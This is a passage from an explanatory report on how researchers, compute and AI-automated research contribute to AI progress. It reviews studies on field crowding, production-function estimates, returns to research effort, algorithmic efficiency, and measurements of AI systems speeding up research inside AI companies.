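The study found a similar pattern in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New terms rose and fell after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules. They rose again, less strongly, after DeepMind introduced the first version of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, in 2018.

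Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that exhaustion is a general feature of science and does not depend on companies. But any successful new method will probably produce a burst of new vocabulary and then a quieter period in which people use it. After AlphaFold, the number of active ideas grew much more than the number of new ones. They say the likely reason is that the program revived research on proteins whose structure nobody had been able to solve. In that case, a breakthrough increased the field's variety, the opposite of what their theory predicts.

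### Crowding in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), an earlier study by Johan Chu and James Evans (who also worked on the AI study), supports the worry about crowding with data from all of science. Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argued that when a field publishes too many papers for anyone to read them all, people cite work that everyone already knows, and promising new papers struggle to win enough readers to become established.

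Chu and Evans found that citations were more concentrated in larger fields. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published about 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields, and new papers were less likely to disrupt older work.

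This evidence covers far more subjects than the computer science study, so it is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of AI. But Chu and Evans measured which papers scientists cite, and a field can progress quickly without replacing its classics. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades without abandoning the transistor. Large fields may also have stable classics because they have already found methods that work.

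AI only partly fits the theory. The transformer paper became a classic within a few years in one of the largest fields in science. This is consistent with Chu and Evans's finding that the rare successes in large fields rise quickly instead of gathering readers gradually. But Lu and colleagues found that the AlexNet and transformer papers' shares of citations each peaked and then fell. That is hard to reconcile with a field stuck on its classics, although people may have stopped citing these papers because everyone knows the methods.

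### When convergence helps

Researchers waste effort if they crowd onto a successful method and all make the same discovery, or if they spread out over alternatives that are mostly bad. To illustrate this trade-off, suppose 1,000 researchers can choose among ten approaches, one of which is v times as productive as each of the others. Progress on each approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

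If the researchers spread out evenly, total progress is 10v + 90. If they all work on the best approach, it is about 31.6v. Concentrating them all is better than spreading them evenly when v is above roughly 4.2. The best arrangement is always a mixture, but it can be very lopsided. If the best approach is ten times as productive as the others (v = 10), 92 per cent of the researchers should work on it, and moving the last 8 per cent to it would reduce total progress by only about 4 per cent.

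A field as concentrated as AI may therefore be making good use of its researchers for now. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient in the short run, but they worry about the next breakthrough. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that everyone knows how good each approach is. In 1995 Vapnik was willing to bet against neural networks, and if the whole field had abandoned them, nobody would have been ready to build AlexNet.

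Their own list of breakthroughs gives mixed support to this concern. AlexNet came from a small group that kept working on an unpopular method. Large language models came mostly from people who scaled up the winning design of 2017, so that breakthrough needed concentrated effort more than a variety of approaches. The three breakthroughs came in 2012, 2017 and 2022, so the gaps between them did not grow as attention narrowed, but three events are far too few to establish a trend.

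Lu and colleagues don't directly measure how fast AI's abilities improve. By other measures, those abilities improved very quickly while attention was narrowing, and the pretraining of language models sped up sharply in 2026. This counts against the view that crowding has already slowed AI down, but it doesn't show that the newcomers caused the improvement, because the companies also bought enormous amounts of computing power. Crowding might still have reduced the benefit of each extra researcher. That would make λ smaller in the growth model, but progress could still speed up if enough people and chips arrived.

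Published papers may also misrepresent how varied AI research is, because companies publish so little of their work. If companies keep their most original work secret, the field is more varied than it looks. But their research could equally be even more uniform than that of universities, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips suited to transformers has good reason to keep its researchers working on transformers.

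## Long-run estimates of what researchers and computing each contribute

AI has gained researchers and computing power at the same time, so estimating what the extra researchers contributed requires separating their effect from that of the extra computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk did this for the whole field since 1970 using a standard economic model, while Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort in several kinds of software. Both studies had to rely heavily on assumptions because the quantities they compared mostly grew together.

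### A production function for AI

Douglas and Verstyuk describe AI research as economists describe a factory, whose output depends on its equipment and its staff:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of AI research, such as the number of papers per year. K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. A stands for everything else that affects productivity, whereas in the idea production function it stands for the level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) sets how much computing matters relative to researchers.

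K is estimated from yearly American investment in computers, divided by the price of computing power and adjusted for depreciation. Nearly all the growth in K comes from falling prices. L is the number of people in US census data who worked as computer scientists or computer systems analysts.

They inferred α from payrolls, because estimating it by regression on these records is unreliable when good years attract people and money. If the equation holds and companies divide their spending between staff and equipment as profitably as they can, staff receive a share of 1 − α of the value the industry adds, and the rest goes to equipment. In 2017, American firms that sold research and development services paid about 80 per cent of their value added to employees, which makes α about 0.2. For the whole US economy, α would be about 0.45.

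With α at 0.2, computing power has to double five times for output to double once, since 32^0.2 = 2. Computing power doubled about every two years, so output should double about every ten years. AI papers and patents grew at roughly that rate.

This arithmetic leaves out growth in the number of researchers. If that number rose by 5 per cent a year, output in the model would double in a little over six years. The full model includes researchers, and it seems to predict growth that is too fast, since papers and patents mostly lie above its line in the early decades and below it in the last one. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that α may have been lower in the past, which would make the early part of the line too steep.

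They fitted only the average value of A, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Even so, the model accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because it's easy to fit one steadily rising series to another. If papers had grown at a constant rate, a model that got the rate wrong by a third would still have accounted for 89 per cent of the variation.

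### What the model implies

If the model is right, doubling the number of researchers raises yearly output by 74 per cent (2^0.8 = 1.74), while doubling computing power raises it by 15 per cent (2^0.2 = 1.15). With the number of researchers unchanged, computing power would have to increase 16-fold to raise output by 74 per cent.

Douglas and Verstyuk nevertheless call Moore's law the main driver of AI progress. Computing power can be the main driver because it has grown so much faster than the number of researchers. If it doubles every two years, it grows 16-fold in eight years, which adds as much to output as doubling the number of researchers.

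A 20 per cent increase in researchers would raise output by 16 per cent. That is close to the initial gain in the earlier example, but here the gain never fades, because nothing in the equation makes ideas harder to find. That assumption may be reasonable for papers, since people can always write more of them, but it is less reasonable for the abilities of AI systems.

The model could easily have missed a slowdown during the AI winters. K and L cover the whole American computing industry, which kept growing while AI funding fell, and the figures before 2000 are ten years apart, so the first winter fits between those for 1970 and 1980. Douglas and Verstyuk note that neither 1974–80 nor 1987–2000 looks like an outlier, but this is weak evidence that the winters did little harm.

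### How well the assumptions hold

Most systems analysts keep businesses' computers working and do no AI research. Counting them distorts the estimate unless AI researchers have always made up the same share of the occupation, and they probably haven't. The occupation's growth slowed after 2000, whereas Akcigit and colleagues found that the number of AI researchers in American industry grew by about 9 per cent a year. The inputs also cover only the United States, while the papers and patents come from worldwide databases, so a Chinese laboratory's expansion raises the model's output without raising its inputs.

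Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI uses a constant share of all computing power, but they also present evidence against this. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for modern AI, had sales equal to 3 per cent of US investment in computers in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose six-fold, the computing power used for AI grew about 15 percentage points a year faster than they assumed. With α at 0.2, this would cut the predicted doubling time for output from ten years to seven.

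That is still much too slow for benchmarks, which doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If total computing power in AI research had grown that fast, the model would predict that output doubles every two and a half years, which fits the benchmarks but not the papers. But the compute behind a few record-setting models can grow faster than the field's total, so this is a weak test. Because K can be measured in such different ways, the same α can fit quite different records.

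Their broadest measure of AI's abilities is an index built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. Each day the index rises by the average improvement in scores, multiplied by the number of tests with improved scores and divided by the number of tests added over the past year. If scores on five tests improve by an average of 10 per cent and 100 tests were added over the past year, the index rises by 0.5 per cent. To some extent the index is another count of papers, because twice as many researchers who each beat the record on a different test would make it grow twice as fast, even if none of the systems got better at anything else.

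The most doubtful number is α. Value added is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, so it excludes the cost of rented computers. An AI company that rents most of its compute could pay nearly all its value added to staff while spending more on compute than on staff. Estimates based on AI companies' spending put computing's share closer to two-thirds. With that share, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 26 per cent instead of 74, and doubling compute would raise it by 59 per cent.

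Douglas and Verstyuk find some support for 0.2 in scaling laws, where the exponent on training compute is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. But scaling laws describe the effect of training a larger model with the same method, and much of researchers' work is finding better methods. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that the two exponents need not be equal.

### Inputs that grow together

The records cannot settle the value of α, however good the fit. Suppose that computing power grows by 35 per cent a year, the number of researchers by 5 per cent and output by 11 per cent. (These are continuous growth rates, so 35 per cent means doubling every two years.) If a is the exponent on computing and b the exponent on researchers, then

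35a + 5b = 11.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Exponent on computing (a) | Exponent on researchers (b) | Growth from computing | Growth from researchers | Effect of doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10.5% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 7% | 4% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 183% |

Another fifty years of the same growth would add no new information, because each year would give the same equation. Douglas and Verstyuk get a single answer because they take α from payrolls and require the exponents to add up to 1. That requirement assumes that doubling both researchers and computers exactly doubles output. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the exponents add up to less than 1.

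*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves researchers out of its equation for algorithmic progress and uses OpenAI's experimental compute as the only research input. This simplification is convenient for forecasting, but an accurate forecast would not show that researchers were unimportant, because OpenAI was also hiring quickly in the same years.

Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for separating the effects of two correlated explanatory quantities. If their correlation is ρ (rho), n years of data are only about as informative as n × (1 − ρ²) years in which the two are uncorrelated. In the figures Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy, the correlation between the level of productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three uncorrelated years.

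Erdil and colleagues estimated λ, the exponent on research effort, at 1.33 from these figures, but the standard error was 0.82, so they could not rule out at the usual confidence level that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. A century of economic growth looks much the same whether researchers caused it or merely became more numerous as the economy grew, so this result is not good evidence that research is useless.

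### Returns to research effort in software

Many studies estimate r, the returns to research effort, by dividing a technology's growth rate by that of research effort. This works when both rates are steady but can give badly wrong estimates for a young technology. For example, a new program with the same ten developers every year may improve quickly at first because the obvious faults are easy to fix. Research effort is not growing, so the estimate of r is infinite, even though the developers achieve less each year.

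The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55 per cent a year and the effort put into it by 23 per cent, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues instead added random variation to the idea production function and searched for the exponents that made Stockfish's record most probable. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into efficiency, treating 100 points of chess rating as about equal to doubling the computer's speed.

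Their estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, or about a third of what the simple method gives. With λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress by 31 per cent at first and eventually makes the program 77 per cent more efficient than it would otherwise have been.

Erdil and colleagues' most precise estimate is for chess, but it is weak evidence about what researchers contribute. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day, which is closer to experimental compute than to a count of researchers. If more volunteers lend their machines, measured effort rises even when nobody new writes any code. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the estimate attributes to the tests some of the progress that came from the ideas.

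Stockfish's jump in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, is an even bigger problem for measuring inflows. It is the clearest contribution from another area in the record, but the statistical model treats it as unusually good luck.

Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published on four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming solvers. SAT solvers decide whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming solvers find the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

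| Area | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range | Eventual gain in efficiency from doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.8 to 5.4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.4 to 13 times |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 2.4 to 119 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.2 to 8.5 times |

The ranges are wide because each rests on one average rate of progress, such as computer vision's efficiency doubling every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The figure for SAT solvers is an indirect estimate. Erdil and colleagues combined a paper's finding that better software had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the assumption that hardware had doubled in speed every two years.

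With so little data, the starting assumptions strongly affect the results. Erdil and colleagues began with a very wide range for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it with the one observation for each area. They also assumed that progress usually starts near the rate that simple division implies. Their results for computer vision and reinforcement learning came out close to those from simple division, as these assumptions would lead us to expect, so the agreement is not independent support for either set of estimates.

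Even the ranges assume that the count of researchers is correct. Suppose that efficiency in a new subject rises ten-fold while the number of specialists grows from 10 to 100 and the number of people in the wider field grows from 1,000 to 2,000. Then r is 1 if the relevant community is the specialists, but 3.3 if it is everyone in the wider field. Erdil and colleagues know of no good way to choose between such counts.

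### Comparing teams in the same year

Researchers and computing both increase from year to year, but in any one year some teams have excellent researchers and few chips, while others have many chips and weaker researchers. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used these differences to separate the contributions of researchers and computing. They compared each of 136 results in image classification and object detection from 2012 to 2021 with others published around the same time.

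They measured a team's progress by how far it improved on the standard systems of the day, counting both the rise in accuracy and the fall in errors, so going from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy counts almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55. To measure a team's quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. It turns the authors' track records into a single score that predicts how often a paper will be cited and where it will be published.

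Across both tasks, 1 per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent more progress, and a 1 per cent higher team score with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent more. These figures imply that a company should spend about a third of its research budget on computing, though the separate estimates for the two tasks range from 29 to 44 per cent. This share is well above the 20 per cent that Douglas and Verstyuk took from payrolls, but both studies give researchers more weight than computing.

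This is better evidence than two trends rising together, but it answers a narrower question. The team score has no natural unit, so a score twice as high doesn't mean twice as many people or people who are twice as good. The best researchers also tend to get the most promising projects. One team's advantage over its rivals may exceed what the field would gain from another such team, since both could make the same discovery.

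Newer studies cover far more research papers but measure influence instead of technical progress. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Papers that reported more computing power received somewhat more citations, but computing explained little of the difference in citations between papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that citations were more strongly linked to processing power than to the number of chips. Neither study can show whether computing improved the work or whether good groups simply had more of it.

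### Newer estimates for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to language models, using the number of papers on language processing to measure research effort. Their central estimate of r was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 per cent range was above 1. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, their estimate was just under 1.

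Ho and Whitfill doubt both measures, largely because of spillovers. The transformer relies on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and came from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed residual connections, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose work OpenAI used. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

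The progress of language models is no easier to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, a method it calls quite unreliable. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. For the same growth in research effort, the highest estimate gives an r almost nine times as large as the lowest does. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. This record is long and consistent, but it concerns a level of performance that nobody has aimed for in years.

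### Telling newcomers from other researchers

In Douglas and Verstyuk's model, L rises by one when a neuroscientist takes a job as a computer scientist, just as it would for a new computer science graduate. If the neuroscientist stays in neuroscience and publishes an idea that AI researchers adopt, L does not change and the benefit appears in A. Erdil and colleagues count authors by subject, so a statistician is included only from their first paper on computer vision. Even a perfect estimate of an extra researcher's value from either method would not show which fields researchers should come from.

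To find out, one could split the count into two groups:

L = N + q × M

N is the number of researchers who trained in AI, M the number who came from another field, and q the value of a newcomer relative to someone who trained in AI. The existing estimates assume q is 1. Measuring q would require data on each researcher's previous field, when they moved, and the progress made in each area of AI. The track records Besiroglu and colleagues collected would be a good start, because someone's earlier papers usually show which field they came from.

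Such data would not be enough if newcomers head for the areas that are already doing best. Erdil and colleagues looked for a natural experiment to get around this problem, but found none that was both convincing and backed by enough data. The ideal event would push people out of a neighbouring field and into some areas of AI more than others. In 1993, for instance, Congress cancelled a partly built particle collider in Texas, and many physicists had to look for other work for reasons unrelated to AI. A similar shock today could help if physicists moved mainly into the few areas of AI where their skills were useful.

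Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, and suggest giving researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much each group discovers. That way, better researchers would not tend to get larger budgets. A company could similarly assign new recruits from statistics or neuroscience to randomly chosen teams. But experiments on the largest models would be extremely expensive, and few organisations could run them.

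The effect of a moderate inflow would also be hard to detect. With the λ estimated for chess, 20 per cent more research effort speeds up progress by about 7 per cent. If progress in a typical area of AI varies by 30 per cent from year to year, a study would need roughly 300 yearly observations with the inflow and 300 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A study comparing fifteen areas that received newcomers with fifteen that did not would need twenty years of data.

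## Researchers, computing and automated research inside AI companies

Estimates for whole fields are a poor guide to the few companies that build the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI, these companies doubled or tripled their staff every year between 2023 and 2025. A new researcher there shares expensive computers with many colleagues, and lately with AI systems that do research.

### Measuring research effort by what companies spend

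Besides people and experimental compute, Cunningham and colleagues count a third input to research effort: the compute that runs AI systems doing research work. With all three, the spending-weighted growth of research effort is

growth of S = s₁ × (growth in researchers) + s₂ × (growth in experimental compute) + s₃ × (growth in compute for AI systems doing research),

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of the research budget that go to each.

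No company publishes these shares, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that researchers and experimental compute both triple every year. This is in line with staff counts and with the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. If every input triples, research effort triples whatever the shares are. Since training efficiency also triples every year, they estimate r, the returns to research effort, at about 1.

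This figure is rough because staff counts include lawyers and salespeople, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate from the total. By another estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1.

Each input's share of spending matters much more once one input grows faster than the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent. If such systems accounted for 5 per cent of research spending on average over those months, their growth alone would have raised research effort by 26 per cent (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26). If researchers account for a third of spending, OpenAI would have had to double their number to get the same gain.

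If the share were 1 per cent instead of 5, the gain would be less than 5 per cent. Even using the true share might give a wrong estimate, because the method assumes that companies already spend each dollar where it helps most. That is doubtful for an input whose use has just grown a hundredfold. As an easy check, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

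### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of released models. The other 90 per cent went on experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

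Researchers therefore influence how a company uses most of its research compute, and a newcomer who is good at choosing experiments could save a lot of it. But newcomers also need compute for their own experiments. If OpenAI had hired 20 per cent more researchers in 2024 without buying more chips, each researcher would have had 17 per cent less compute.

The estimate covers a single year, before AI systems did much research. The 90 per cent includes training large models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it was available for testing researchers' ideas.

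### Why two estimates from the same companies disagree

Having less compute each hurts researchers less if they can make up for the shortage. Using the same four companies for both estimates, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and at about zero when they counted full-size experiments.

Suppose, for example, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before relative to salaries, even though each chip-hour costs less. Over the same period, companies shift their spending from people to computing. If they are buying chip-hours, they have spent more on something that became cheaper, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But if they are buying full-size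 experiments, the extra spending went to something that became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

The second estimate is also flawed because training compute is on both sides of its equation. Whitfill and Wu derived research compute from training compute, then used training compute to help explain research compute per employee. This overlap partly explains why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

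The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the level at which researchers and computing stop being good substitutes.

A further doubt is that Epoch AI puts OpenAI's experimental compute at nine times its final training compute, while Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third. Different definitions must explain part of this 27-fold gap. Using the wrong ratio would not affect either estimate if the ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both if the ratio changed over the decade.

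Whitfill and Wu's model includes one way around a shortage of compute. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at full size from tests a thousandth as large, the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. The scaling laws that physicists helped develop at OpenAI are one tool for making such predictions. Whitfill and Wu hold this predictive ability constant, so their model leaves out improvements in it, which are one of the most valuable contributions from a neighbouring field.

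### Improvements that depend on large computers

Studies of training efficiency usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption, starting from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

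Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. They also compared it with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. At this small scale, the tested improvements together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, they estimated a total saving of less than 100-fold.

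They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance level both had to reach. If the trend held up to a training budget typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. This corrected the advice that OpenAI's physicists had given in 2020 and gave a 3.7-fold gain at the same budget. The same figure is a rough estimate of how much efficiency a company lost by following the mistaken advice.

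The remaining improvements multiplied the gain by only 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88 per cent of the total.

This creates a problem for anyone who divides progress by research effort. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company used the same transformer design every year and only bought more computers, its efficiency would still grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM with the same budget. Measured against an older transformer, it wouldn't grow at all. If the company's research effort tripled each year, the first comparison would give an r of 0.44, even though its new researchers had discovered nothing. The gains would be due to the people who invented the transformer in 2017 and to whoever paid for the computers.

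The figure of 352 is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and a small error in the trend becomes large when extrapolated that far. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better training data might explain the difference, in which case these figures understate researchers' contribution.

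If Gundlach and colleagues are right, outsiders with few chips are at a disadvantage regardless of their ability. A method that would matter a great deal at full scale may look mediocre in a university laboratory, and its inventor may give it up. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because companies were adding compute and wanted methods suited to it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that work better at a fixed scale.

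### AI systems as a new supply of researchers

AI companies can now get more research labour without recruiting people. Anthropic reports that AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). However, the easiest quarter of the work may have contributed much less than a quarter of the progress.

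METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's work. Its staff saw data on performance, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

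METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues from METR's result that research labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of compute. If METR is right, this rules out the strongest claims that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later.

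A pseudonymous writer suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Anthropic may have got a one-time boost from training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, just as OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found that reasoning models had sped up progress on three of four measures of AI's abilities.

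METR's staff agree with nostalgebraist that other causes probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so they disagree mainly about 2026. Much of the best evidence about that year is secret.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published a more direct measure of part of its progress. *Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

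In November 2026 METR staff fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, this means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by 17 per cent.

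The earlier rate was low partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, so the sevenfold increase does not mean that research effort also grew sevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Mowshowitz also notes that the sample of held-out code was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

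The physicist Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on the later stages of training.

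AI systems may have contributed to the change in OpenAI's trend, but a simpler explanation may be that OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used computers it already had. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum commenter gw recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

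This explanation relies on public remarks and guesses about training times, but it fits the date of the break well. If it is right, people OpenAI hired in 2024 contributed to progress that nobody outside the company could see until 2026. An analyst comparing each year's hiring with that year's progress would have concluded that the 2024 hires achieved nothing, and would have given the staff of 2026 too much credit.

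### How AI assistance can magnify an inflow

Newcomers who improve AI methods also make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help with further research. This adds to the effect of an inflow of researchers, however much AI has contributed to research so far.

Cunningham and colleagues track AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that making methods 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by 0.065 points. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, that gain would increase research effort by about 1 per cent. With r at 1, the extra effort would improve methods by another 1 per cent, so progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers.

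To estimate the effect, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points in the relevant period, so reported productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). On these figures, an initial 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.4 per cent. If researchers account for a third of spending, a permanent 20 per cent increase in their number would eventually make methods about 16 per cent more efficient, compared with 6 per cent without this feedback.

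That estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Making people more productive also raises research effort less than proportionally when much of that effort consists of compute. If people's work is only a third of research effort, the same survey implies 3 per cent a point, and the total effect is 1.2 per cent instead of 2.4.

The threshold is also uncertain. If training efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, which the higher estimate already exceeds. Inflows give a field a limited head start before it reaches the threshold, but after that a small early advantage could keep growing, at least until something else ran short.

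### Which parts of research AI can do

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are already better than experts at getting results from limited compute. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models had to design experiments and interpret the results for eight research problems. The same coding program ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each model had up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

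The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37), and the expert's runs cost about 30 times as much. Models' compute advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but the scores they reached by the end of their runs kept improving at the old rate, doubling about every 15 months.

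The study gave models their research problems, and models seem to be weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 77 per cent for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at matching specific approaches. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a model with an excellent idea that nobody else had would get a low score.

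AI systems also seem to run out of improvements sooner than people do. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run and the human costs from interviews, but they suggest that a company could not yet replace its best researchers by running more AI systems.

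### If AI systems replace newcomers

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the compute it already has. Suppose a company with 5,000 human researchers gets AI systems that do the work of another million. Hiring 1,000 more people would have increased its research labour by 20 per cent before the AI systems arrived, but would increase it by 0.1 per cent afterwards. If labour is a third of research effort and effort triples every year, those 1,000 people would bring progress forward by less than three hours.

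Money would still matter, perhaps more than before. A company that could get research labour by running more AI systems could spend a larger budget without pushing up researchers' pay. But the chips running those systems could also run experiments or serve customers, so research would be limited by computing rather than by people. More money from investors could then speed up progress a great deal, while physicists moving into the field would make hardly any difference.

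### If AI makes human judgement more valuable

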